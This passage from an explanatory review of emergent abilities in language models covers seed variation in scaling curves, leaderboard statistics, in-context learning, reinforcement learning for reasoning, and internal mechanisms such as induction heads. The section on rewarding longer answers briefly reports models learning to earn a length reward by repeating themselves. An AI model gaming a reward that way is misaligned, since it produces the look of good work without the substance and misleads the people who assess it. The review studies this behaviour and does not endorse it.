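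The real experiment gave similar results. The mode of the scores jumped at a certain model size, while the mean rose more smoothly. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it got at least 20% of the long sums right. Both the share of successful runs and their average score increased gradually with size, apart from a sudden change between two and three layers.

They also trained 250 models of each size to count from one number to another, using sequences of up to 30 numbers for training and 60 for testing. When they drew one curve for each seed, some curves jumped and others rose almost in a straight line, although the data and settings were the same. Successful runs also improve slowly as models grow, so a curve whose points all come from that cluster can rise smoothly. The two curves that Zhao and colleagues display are the most extreme of the 250, so they show what is possible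 rather than typical. The same seed also gives unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so each curve is a series of separate random draws.

The counting task also produced a U-shaped curve, though its questions contained no obvious trap. With four layers, the mean score fell and then rose as the models got wider. The mean of the successful runs, here those above 50%, kept improving, and only the chance of success dipped. For example, if that chance went from 60% to 30% to 80%, while successful runs scored 70%, 80% and 90% and failed runs scored zero, the overall mean would go from 42% to 24% to 72%. Someone who saw only the overall mean could easily mistake the dip for models getting worse at counting.

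### The threshold that remains

Some thresholds remain despite the variation between random seeds. In the addition experiment, no model of the smallest size could handle the longer sums. A cluster of successful models appeared suddenly, at three layers in one series and at two heads per layer in the other, rather than separating gradually from the failures. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity the task requires. On the counting task, one-layer models reached near-perfect accuracy at lengths they were trained on, but none could count much further, however wide they were.

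Unlike the threshold in Wei and colleagues' graphs, this threshold therefore marks the smallest size at which some run can succeed, and most runs may still fail there. If one run in five succeeds at that size, someone who trains a single model has an 80% chance of concluding that the size is too small. Someone who trains ten has an 89% chance of seeing at least one success. If one small model fails a test for a dangerous ability, that would be weak evidence that models of that size can't have it.

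### Eighty restarts of Qwen

Pretraining a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with two published Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. They used 80 seeds in the main comparisons.

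With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most of the smaller models scored close to 0% on MMLU. With 10%, they split into two clusters, one still near 0% and the other at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around chance level or better. The larger model showed the same split at lower shares, and with 10% MMLU questions it consistently scored around 25% or higher.

The models near 0% failed because they didn't produce a valid answer. Those in the upper cluster had relearned to answer in the required form, and some had also recovered part of the original model's knowledge. This fits Zhao and colleagues' view that learning the answer format drives the jump on MMLU. However, the flat stretch in the published MMLU curves is at about 25%, because the usual scoring compares the probabilities of the options and so can't produce an invalid answer. The Qwen experiment shows that restarts can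 cluster, but it reproduces a jump from 0% to 25%, whereas the published jump starts at about 25%.

The larger model also went through its training data five times and the smaller one twice, so size may not be the only reason the larger model succeeded more consistently. The restarts share most of their weights, since only the top of the network was random. Fully independent runs could vary more, or in other ways.

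Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on a grammar task, with 80 seeds per setting. The models had to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the right verb to move is "does", the main clause's auxiliary, but a model that always moves the first auxiliary will move "doesn't". In training, both rules gave the same answer for every statement the models had to turn into a question, so these examples didn't show which rule was correct. Other training sentences, which the models only had to copy, could provide some evidence for one rule or the other.

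When 90% of the copied sentences favoured the correct rule, three-layer models clustered around 70% on the revealing test questions. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models were more consistent in applying a rule, though not always the right one. An average of 70% could therefore come from a group of models that all score about 70%, or from one in which seven in ten score 100% and the rest score 0%.

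### The clusters under continuous metrics

Exact match can turn a steady improvement into a jump, so it might also turn an ordinary spread of results into two clusters. To check this on addition, Zhao and colleagues took the highest loss on any single token in each answer and averaged it over all the answers. This measure changes continuously with the model's probabilities, but the runs still formed clusters.

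Using the highest loss is debatable because it depends only on the weakest token in an answer and so resembles exact match. Zhao and colleagues chose it because mistakes are rare and an average over all the tokens would hide them. Schaeffer and colleagues would presumably prefer the average, which is closer to their count of wrong tokens.

The check on MMLU avoids this objection because it uses the loss in the ordinary way. With 10% MMLU questions in the training mixture, the losses of the smaller Qwen models still formed more than one cluster. Zhao and colleagues applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. If there were really only one peak, a departure this large would occur less than once in a thousand times. With 5% MMLU questions, the losses formed clusters even among models that had equally poor accuracy.

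The clusters also don't seem to come from general differences in how well training went. The distribution of training loss across 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, and models with similar losses could still differ sharply on a particular task.

### Whether luck explains the published jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* relied on models far larger than these, and nobody has trained GPT-3 or PaLM from dozens of seeds. The closest independent evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open language models trained from scratch with several seeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* compares ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. On a simple test of repeating a sequence from earlier in the prompt, some seeds of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million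 parameters. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%. The study scores success on a single prompt, so it provides little evidence about results on a whole benchmark.

If luck plays a large part, scaling curves should often fall back after a jump. Zhao and colleagues point to BIG-Bench tasks with low linearity, whose scores go up and down. Wei and colleagues' examples mostly rise and stay up, but many of them couldn't have fallen back, since the jump comes at the largest model. Wide gaps between model sizes would also hide the effect of luck. If the chance of success went from 5% at 13 billion parameters to 95% at 175 billion, almost every version of GPT-3 would show a jump between those sizes.

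On BIG-Bench, 25 tasks emerged with the largest PaLM model. If the model had only a small chance of learning each task, luck alone is unlikely to explain so many. But if it had an even chance of learning each of 50 tasks, we would expect it to learn about 25. A second PaLM trained from a different random seed would then learn about the same number, but many of the tasks would be different. If the two models learned nearly the same tasks, luck in single runs would be a poor explanation, unless many of the tasks depended on a shared skill, such as following the answer format, that a model might learn or fail to learn by luck.

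### Thousands of models at once

Kun Sun and Rong Wang looked for jumps in a much larger sample. *Breaking Myths in LLM Scaling and Emergent Abilities with a Comprehensive Statistical Analysis* (2025), which Berti and colleagues summarize, analyses two snapshots of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that scores all models on the same tests. One snapshot has 1,186 models and six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K's mathematical word problems. The other has 4,569 models and six harder benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics.

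None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. The fitted curves were continuous but went up and down in U shapes or waves. On the easier benchmarks, gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters, and on the harder ones above about 84 billion. On three of the harder benchmarks, scores declined beyond that point. Sun and Wang call this pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

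In *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024) argue that claims about language models in general shouldn't rest on a few famous ones, just as psychologists wouldn't describe human memory after testing five people. They used 1,186 models from the same leaderboard, collected in January 2024. They note that most evaluations cover 30 or fewer of the more than 120,000 models on Hugging Face.

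Using a larger sample of models can correct for a small one, but averaging their scores can also hide jumps. Suppose four model families each jump from 25% to 65% on a test, at 2, 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters respectively. Their average score is 25% below 2 billion parameters, rises 10 points at each jump, and reaches 65% at 30 billion. With more families and some noise, the average would look like a gradual slope even though every family had jumped.

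Different model families probably have thresholds at different sizes, since PaLM and LLaMA models have beaten larger models from other families. Sun and Wang ordered the models by parameter count, which doesn't account for the amount or quality of their training text. Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence applies only within a family, so comparing unrelated models doesn't directly test their claim.

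The statistical method makes sharp jumps even harder to see. Sun and Wang used generalized additive mixed models, which fit a smooth, flexible curve to the data. Such a curve can be steep but can't contain a vertical step, so the finding of continuous curves is partly built into the method. They allowed for differences between architectures by treating architecture as a random effect. In its usual form, this shifts the whole curve up or down for each architecture, but doesn't let each architecture's curve jump at a different model size.

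The mix of models in the collection can also affect the curve. Sun and colleagues report that 63% of the 1,186 models were fine-tuned, meaning trained further from an existing model. Another 15% were instruction-tuned, and only 13.5% were purely pretrained. More than half used the Llama architecture. Many of the models are therefore probably closely related, and together they provide far less information than 1,186 separate training runs would. Purely pretrained models differed significantly from instruction-tuned ones on all six benchmarks, so if tuned models are more common at some sizes than at others, the mix alone could produce a bend or a wave in the curve.

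Only about 2% of the models, roughly two dozen, had 35 to 80 billion parameters, compared with 39% that had 3 to 7 billion. A few poorly trained large models could therefore cause a decline at the upper end.

The results are still useful to someone who has to guess a downloaded model's abilities from its parameter count. They suggest that the guess will be poor and that no single size separates models that have an ability from those that lack it. They are weak evidence against jumps in ability within a model family.

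### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations can apply to the same curve. A benchmark may contain easy and hard questions whose trends cancel, while each model's success on the easy ones also depends on its random seed. An all-or-nothing metric could then make the rise look even steeper. The pooled leaderboard curves are compatible with nearly any trend within individual model families.

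Researchers could separate the effect of question difficulty from luck by training perhaps 20 models with different random seeds, all at one size where the score is still flat, and using other models to sort the questions into easy and hard. If the score is flat because results on easy and hard questions cancel out, nearly all 20 models should be above chance on the easy questions and below it on the hard ones. If luck matters more, a few models should already be well above chance on the whole test, while the others show no sign of the ability.

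The seed results also bear on Du and colleagues' claim that an ability depends on pretraining loss. A loss threshold could produce two clusters by itself if it fell in the middle of the runs' losses, with runs just below it succeeding and runs just above it failing. Plotting each run's loss against its task score would test this. If successful and failed runs of the same size have the same losses, pretraining loss doesn't determine which models gain the ability. Du and colleagues had only three runs past the threshold, so they would have had little chance of noticing this.

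The most informative step for the leaderboard data would be to plot a separate curve for each family against training compute, using only purely pretrained models. If the curves were still gradual, Sun and Wang would have a strong case against abrupt emergence. If they jumped at different points, pooling the families would have hidden the jumps. This test would require families like Pythia, with many closely spaced sizes and preferably several seeds for each.

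## Prompting and later training as the source of the jump

Jumps can also come from the way testers prompt a model or from training after pretraining. The second half of the survey by Wei and colleagues covers both kinds of technique. They call a technique emergent if it has no effect on small models or harms their performance, but helps larger ones. The table gives some of their examples.

| Technique | What it involves | Smallest model it helped |
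|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad | Training a model to write out intermediate results, here for eight-digit addition | LaMDA, 40 million parameters |
| Self-evaluation | Asking a model how likely its own answer is to be true | Anthropic model, 52 billion |
| Chain of thought | Solved examples that show the working, here for mathematical word problems | LaMDA, 68 billion |
| Instruction tuning | Further training on many tasks phrased as instructions | FLAN, a tuned LaMDA, 68 billion |
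| Explanations | Solved examples with an explanation after each answer | Gopher, 280 billion |

Instruction tuning hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Berti and colleagues say that scratchpads help only models with over 100 billion parameters, but Wei and colleagues put the threshold at 40 million.

### Why written steps might need a large model

A model has a fixed number of layers, but if it writes down intermediate steps, it can use them as input for further calculation. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (Ye, Pham and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that, under standard assumptions, this expands the range of problems transformers can solve.

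Writing out the steps of a solution helps only if the model usually gets each step right. Suppose a model gets 10% of problems right when it answers directly, and a written solution takes five steps. If it gets each step right half the time, it finishes correctly in 3% of cases, so writing out the steps lowers its accuracy. At 80% per step, it succeeds in 33% of cases. The technique starts to help at about 63% per step. A technique can therefore start to help at a certain model size even if accuracy with and without it improves steadily as models grow.

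Later models reason in steps at much smaller sizes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested purely pretrained models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion parameters, got 71% right, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 got 46%. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how these models do without written steps, so the results don't show at what size chain-of-thought prompting starts to help, but they do show that a model can work through hard problems with less than a tenth of the parameters LaMDA needed to benefit from it. Better training text, with many more worked solutions, is a likely reason. The threshold for instruction tuning fell almost at once. Wei and colleagues already mention another team that had succeeded with smaller models from Google's T5 family.

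### Taking away the examples

Most of the jumps in Wei and colleagues' survey appeared when testers put solved examples in the prompt. *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined which abilities remain without such examples. According to Berti and colleagues' summary, the study covered 22 tasks and four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon). Lu and colleagues compared prompts with and without examples, and models with and without instruction tuning, to separate the two effects.

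Without examples, the models did only marginally better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were questions on Hindu mythology, which a model can answer from memory, and a test of the grammar of nonsense words, which requires knowledge of language but little reasoning. Lu and colleagues infer that the jumps on other tasks come from in-context learning, and that what looks like reasoning is in-context learning combined with memory and linguistic skill. They also conclude that instruction tuning improves performance without giving a model the ability to reason.

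The result shows that these models needed the examples, but there is more than one possible reason. One is that examples show a model what the task is and what form the answer should take. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models that had only been pretrained, without giving them examples, and often got badly formatted or nonsensical answers. With enough attempts, the same models produced well-formed answers and solved complex problems. A model that fails without examples may therefore have the skill but misinterpret the prompt.

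Even if the inference is right, it doesn't explain why in-context learning becomes good enough at a particular size, such as 100 billion parameters, for performance on a reasoning task to jump.

Berti and colleagues also object that the models Lu and colleagues tested are out of date. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 83.3% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, compared with 13.4% for GPT-4o. Lu and colleagues' results may be correct for the models of 2023 but provide little evidence about models trained specifically to reason.

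### Flipped and arbitrary labels

A model can use solved examples in the prompt to recognize a task it already knows or to learn a new rule. With ordinary examples, both usually lead to the same answer. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) separated the two uses by changing the examples' labels.

One test flipped the labels in the prompt, calling every positive film review negative and every negative one positive, but scored the answers by the ordinary labels. A model that relies on what it already knows should keep a high score, while one that follows the examples should fall below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with ordinary labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, averaged over several tasks. PaLM models went as low as 31%, while the scores of small models fell only slightly.

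GPT-3 doesn't fit a simple rule about size, because even its 175-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell only to the level of guessing. Jerry Wei and colleagues therefore count every GPT-3 model as small, which makes their conclusion about size partly circular. The sizes of text-davinci-002 and some of the other models were not public. PaLM gives the cleanest comparison because its three versions, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, had the same training data.

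Another test replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", so that a model had to work out from the examples what each word stood for. This lowered the accuracy of small models much more than that of large ones. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM stayed near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and rose well above it at 540 billion. Its accuracy at detecting hate speech jumped between 8 and 62 billion. On several other tasks, including judging film reviews, even small models did better than chance. In-context learning therefore has its own thresholds in model size, which vary by task.

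The metric could also contribute to these jumps, since accuracy can jump even if larger models only gradually give more weight to the examples. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports log likelihood, a continuous measure, alongside accuracy in flipped-label tests of LLaMA and Falcon models. Performance was usually significantly worse with flipped labels on both measures, so the ordinary meaning of the labels still influenced these models' predictions.

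Instruction tuning had mixed effects. With arbitrary labels, it improved the 8-billion-parameter PaLM by 9.6 points, almost to the level of the untuned 62-billion-parameter version, although Jason Wei and colleagues' survey had reported that instruction tuning did harm at 8 billion parameters. With flipped labels, no tuned PaLM model scored below chance, as a model that followed those labels would. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthened the learning of new rules, but strengthened reliance on prior knowledge more. This may depend on the kind of tuning, since text-davinci-002 had also been trained to follow instructions and followed flipped labels readily. Further training can also destroy in-context learning, as it did in Elhady and colleagues' Basque experiment.

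### Rewarding longer answers

Reasoning models such as o1 get much of their ability from reinforcement learning. A program usually checks the model's answers to mathematics and programming problems. Developers have reported "aha moments" during this training, in which a model seems to suddenly start re-evaluating its own work.

Ye, Pham and colleagues looked for the simplest reward that produces such behaviour. They call a behaviour emergent if a model doesn't show it in ordinary step-by-step answers without special prompting. This definition doesn't involve model size or a jump. Their formula gives 80% of the weight to a correct final answer and 20% to an exploration reward, which ignores correctness. The simplest exploration reward favours longer answers.

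With this reward, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began to check its results and revisit its mistakes. In one geometry problem, it derived a side length of zero, noted that a rectangle must have a nonzero area, and returned to an earlier step to find the error. When Ye, Pham and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, Llama did not do this, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did it in mathematics but not in programming. The behaviour therefore depended on the starting model and the subject as well as the reward.

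The paper's comparison of the two rewards used answer length to measure search. This is a weak test when the reward itself favours length, and some models learned to earn that reward by repeating themselves. The solutions reproduced in the paper are better evidence because they contain real checks and corrections.

The accuracy gains are also easy to misread. Ye, Pham and colleagues report that the Llama model improved by 23 points on MATH-500. Most of that gain came from training on long solutions written by another reasoning model, which raised the score from 50.6% to 70.2%. Reinforcement learning then added 3.2 points. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that went straight to reinforcement learning rose from 13.3% to 23.3% on the 2024 AIME, which is three more of the competition's 30 problems. The paper says that backtracking and self-correction already occur in pretraining text, but less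 often than plain step-by-step reasoning.

### From reliable steps to better plans

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, give an account of what changes during this training. They divide the tokens of a solution into planning tokens, which belong to phrases that steer the argument, such as "let's try a different approach", and execution tokens, which are all the others, including the calculations. To find the planning phrases, they collected sequences of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions.

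Across eight models, training often began with the model quickly becoming more certain of its execution tokens. A single wrong calculation can ruin a solution, so reliable steps come first. Planning phrases then became more varied, and answers became longer and more accurate. In this account, an aha moment occurs when a model discovers a useful strategy and training starts to reinforce it.

A longer solution has room for more planning phrases, so the fact that variety, length and accuracy rose together doesn't show that better planning caused the gains. Wang, Xu and colleagues provide stronger evidence by changing the training to put more weight on planning tokens. According to Berti and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 6.1 points higher on AIME with this change than with the standard method.

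The two phases overlap, and the first was short or absent in models that were already strong, so the account doesn't require a sudden change. *Logic-RL* (2025) looked for an aha moment and found none. Its model was already reflecting on and verifying its answers by the tenth training step, and did so more often as its performance improved.

### A plateau and then a jump

Reinforcement learning can nevertheless produce very abrupt gains. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language based on a puzzle game about sorting robots, so no model could have seen it before. In one family of problems, the model had to write a program that recognizes a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each.

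Sun, Cao and colleagues found that the model learned nothing when they rewarded only perfect programs, because none of its attempts succeeded. They therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case a program passed. This alone left almost no programs fully correct, but the model began to succeed occasionally. They then switched to rewarding only perfect programs. For about 450 steps the model solved under 1% of the problems, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

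A feedback loop can explain this shape. Each training step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, and under this method the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the model gets a problem it can learn from about once every 13 steps. At one in 100 it gets about seven per step, and at one in 10 it gets about 39. Each improvement therefore speeds up the next. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result for training on problems of mixed length, where the model gets almost no reward on the next harder length for a long time and then quickly masters it.

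Both papers compare the jump to grokking, but grokking normally means that a model improves on unseen examples long after fitting its training examples. Here the model also fails on the training problems until the jump. Partial credit matters more here than in the debate over metrics, because the model would not have learned the task without partial credit as a reward.

In tests on a different programming task, simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and some new combinations of familiar elements, but they remained weak when a problem required a qualitatively different approach.

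### Bringing out an ability or creating one

Yue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning, as developers practised it in 2025, mostly brings out abilities a model already has. They compared models before and after this training by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

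An invented example with two problems shows how both results can hold.

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Lucky guesses could inflate scores when a model gets many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. Of 25 such word problems that the original model had answered correctly, 24 had at least one correct line of reasoning. They also found that the original model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but checked this on only two problems. Training on solutions from a stronger model did extend what a model could solve. They leave open whether larger or better reinforcement learning could do the same.

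Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that falling scores at many attempts don't show that a model has learned nothing new. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is practically certain to solve it in 256, so more training on that problem can't raise its score at 256 attempts. But the extra training can make the model's answers less varied and leave it unable to solve other problems. In their experiment, training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised the score at one attempt from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered the score at 256 attempts from 75.2% to 70.6%.

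During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Part of this could be chance, since a model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time fails 256 times in a row in 28% of cases. More convincingly, when Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems that it had just failed in all eight attempts, its score at 256 attempts rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

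The disagreement also depends on how many failures count as lacking an ability. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem with five steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the problem in 0.24% of attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 70%, it solves the problem in 17% of attempts. They call this a new ability, even though the model only became better at steps it could already do. They trained models on single operations in invented systems of algebra and tested them on problems with two to five operations. Success on these problems correlated closely with the product of the success rates on the steps.

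By their standard, a model lacks an ability if its success rate is below about 2.3%, roughly the highest rate consistent with 128 straight failures. A model with a success rate of 0.24% falls well below that, yet has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, a number Yue and colleagues consider practical. If training then made the model succeed reliably, the 2.3% standard would imply that training had created the ability, while Yue and colleagues would say it was already there. When testing a model for dangerous abilities, 128 failures are therefore weak evidence of what it could do after a modest amount of further training.

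Zhang and colleagues measured more directly how much the trained model adds. They let Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. This affected about 4% of tokens and raised the score from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model did, was alone enough to raise its score to 13.2%.

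The untrained model could evidently do most of the reasoning once something else made a few decisions for it, but those decisions contained information it lacked. When Zhang and colleagues replaced those decisions with the model's own first choices, it reached only 14.7%. Further raising the probability of its most likely solutions also gave no consistent gain on these problems, so reinforcement learning did more than strengthen the model's existing preferences.

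Studies of the models' internal activity are also divided. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in reinforcement learning and active by the end, and takes this as evidence that training built something new. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed which answers a model produced but not how it internally represented errors in arithmetic reasoning. Both could be right, because training might add a few features for planning a solution without changing how the model represents arithmetic errors.

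## Abrupt learning inside the network

An ability could also improve suddenly because something changes abruptly inside the network. Any such explanation has to be consistent with the pretraining loss, which falls smoothly. Two theories from 2023 explain how new skills can appear under this condition, one by assuming thousands of sudden changes inside the network and the other without requiring any.

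### Many small steps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible units. They call these units quanta, after Max Planck's packets of energy. A quantum might be a single fact, or a procedure such as continuing a numbered list. They assume that a network has either learned a quantum or not, and that it learns the most useful quanta first. They also assume that usefulness follows a power law, so the share of tokens that depend on the kth most common quantum is

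p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. Suppose each token depends on one quantum, and the loss on such a token is b before the network has learned the quantum and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of a, plus (b − a) times the share of tokens whose quantum it still lacks. That share is the sum of p_k over all k greater than n. For large n the sum is close to an integral:

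∫ₙ^∞ k^−(α+1) dk = n^−α / α

The loss above the floor a therefore falls as n^−α, a smooth power law, even though the network learns each quantum in a single step. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the loss falls as N^−α, the form that Kaplan and colleagues measured.

The steps don't show in the overall loss because each one is tiny. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 in the Pythia models. At that value, learning the 1,001st quantum removes less than a hundredth of a percent of the loss above the floor. Increasing the number of learned quanta tenfold removes only 17% of it.

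The theory also predicts how loss depends on training data. If a network needs a fixed number of examples that use a quantum before it learns that quantum, loss falls with the number of examples D as D^(−α/(α+1)), where α is the exponent for parameters. The parameter exponent in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula was 0.34, which implies a data exponent of 0.25, but the measured one was 0.28. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which the quantization model predicts the parameter exponent well but tends to underestimate the exponent for training steps. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, makes the two exponents equal. That would imply a data exponent of 0.34, so the measured value lies between the two models' predictions.

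Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 versions of the parity problem that Barak and his co-workers had used, each with its own three relevant digits out of 100. The most common version came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The average loss fell smoothly, roughly as predicted, but each version had its own threshold of network size or data, below which the network failed and above which it succeeded. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that language works the same way, because parity problems were already known for sudden learning.

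The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They explain the gradual cases by assuming that several quanta help to predict the same token. This assumption makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve.

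"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also looked for the quanta themselves. It took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those whose prediction seemed to rely on the same parameters. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing number sequences. If the groups correspond to quanta, their sizes should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of 1.08. The measured exponent was 1.24, which agrees within its uncertainty of at least 0.2, but that uncertainty is large. Learning ten times as many quanta would remove 17% of the loss above the floor at an exponent of 1.08, and 42% at 1.24.

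*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law of subtasks from the structure of the data, which supports one of the three assumptions. It also suggests that networks learn the quanta gradually and in parallel, which would give an equally smooth total.

If the network does learn individual skills (quanta) suddenly, the theory offers a simple reason why scores on BIG-Bench tasks improve so differently. Scores jump on a task that depends on one quantum, or on several that the network learns at about the same time. They rise steadily if the task's quanta are spread widely through the order of learning. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same theory to training with limited text. Repeating the same text adds no new rare skills, so extra parameters help less when text is scarce.

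### New combinations without a sudden step

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, treat competence at a skill as a fraction between 0 and 1. They assume that understanding any passage takes several skills, drawn at random from a very large set. Their example is a sentence in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To know who "they" are, a reader needs grammar, a grasp of cause and effect, and knowledge of demonstrations. Arora and Goyal imagine attaching a question to each passage, such as "Who feared violence?", and assume that a model's error rate on these questions closely follows how far its loss is above the lowest possible value.

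Increasing parameters and data tenfold roughly halves that part of the loss, and so halves the errors. If the passages are then joined in twos, and a double passage counts as wrong when the model errs on either half, the error rate about doubles, returning to its level for single passages before the increase. If each passage needs k skills, a double passage needs 2k, which can be treated as k pairs. The calculation that applied to single skills before the increase therefore applies to pairs of skills after it. Another tenfold increase extends it to groups of four, and a third to groups of eight.

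For example, suppose each passage needs eight skills and the model errs on 5% of passages. Arora and Goyal's formula guarantees that, for at least 80% of skills, the model errs on at most about 17% of the passages that need the skill. Once the overall error rate falls to 2.5%, the same guarantee holds for at least 80% of pairs of skills.

Most of these combinations can't have appeared in the training text. With 10,000 skills there are about 10³² ways to choose eight in order, while a large training text has around 10¹³ tokens. A model that can handle most groups of eight must therefore be combining skills in ways that weren't in its training text.

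Abilities improve gradually in this account, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". A task that needs eight skills at once takes about 1,000 times as much scale to learn as a task that needs one. Someone who tests only models from the middle of that range will find that they have the simple ability but are weak at the complex one.

The argument assumes that errors follow the loss. This can fail, since Elhady and colleagues' Basque models had nearly equal losses but differed by seven points in accuracy. The theory also doesn't explain what in the network does the combining, so researchers have to look inside it to find out.

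### Induction heads

The best-known example of a sudden internal change comes from Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which studied a pair of attention heads that work together to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and, some lines later, has "Ms" again. The first head, in an earlier layer, adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Okafor" carries a record of "Ms". At the second "Ms", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, attends to "Okafor" because of that record and makes it a more probable next word. The pair can do this with any two tokens, even if they never occurred together in training.

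Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the difference in loss between the 500th and 50th tokens of a text, which shows how much a model benefits from what it has already read. This measure is broader than performance on solved examples. In every model with more than one layer, most of the benefit from earlier text appeared during a short period early in training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss showed a small bump, so at least one internal change is large enough to show in the total loss.

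Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads caused the improvement in in-context learning by altering the architecture so that the heads could form earlier or later. The timing of the improvement shifted to match. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the in-context learning. The evidence for large models is mostly correlational, so it is less certain that induction heads account for most of their in-context learning.

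Induction heads can't by themselves explain the jumps that Wei and colleagues collected. They form early in training in models of almost every size, so GPT-3 very probably had them at both 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The ability they provide appears suddenly during training. For an ability to appear only in a larger model, size must also affect whether or when its circuit forms.

### Why attention waits and then shifts

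Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, explain why circuits of this kind should form suddenly. Attention is sparse when a head draws on only a few of the available tokens. They devised a task simple enough to analyse with equations. The input is a sequence of T random vectors, each a list of d numbers, and the right answer is a fixed transformation of the last vector. The network has to learn which vector to attend to and how to transform it.

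At the start it attends to all the vectors equally, so the last one gets a share of only 1/T. Let A be that share, s the lead of the last vector's attention score over the others, and w the progress made on the transformation. While A is small, and leaving out the noise from irrelevant vectors, the equations reduce to

dw/dt = A/√d

ds/dt = A·w/√d

with A ≈ eˢ/T. Both quantities change slowly at first because A is tiny. Attention doesn't shift at all while w is zero, since finding the right vector is no help to a network that can't yet use it. Once w has grown a little, attention begins to move towards the last vector. That speeds up learning of the transformation, which in turn speeds up the shift in attention. The table gives the solution of these equations, with time in units of T√d.

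| Time | Progress on the transformation (w) | Attention to the right vector, relative to an equal share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 1.25 | 3.0 | 90 |

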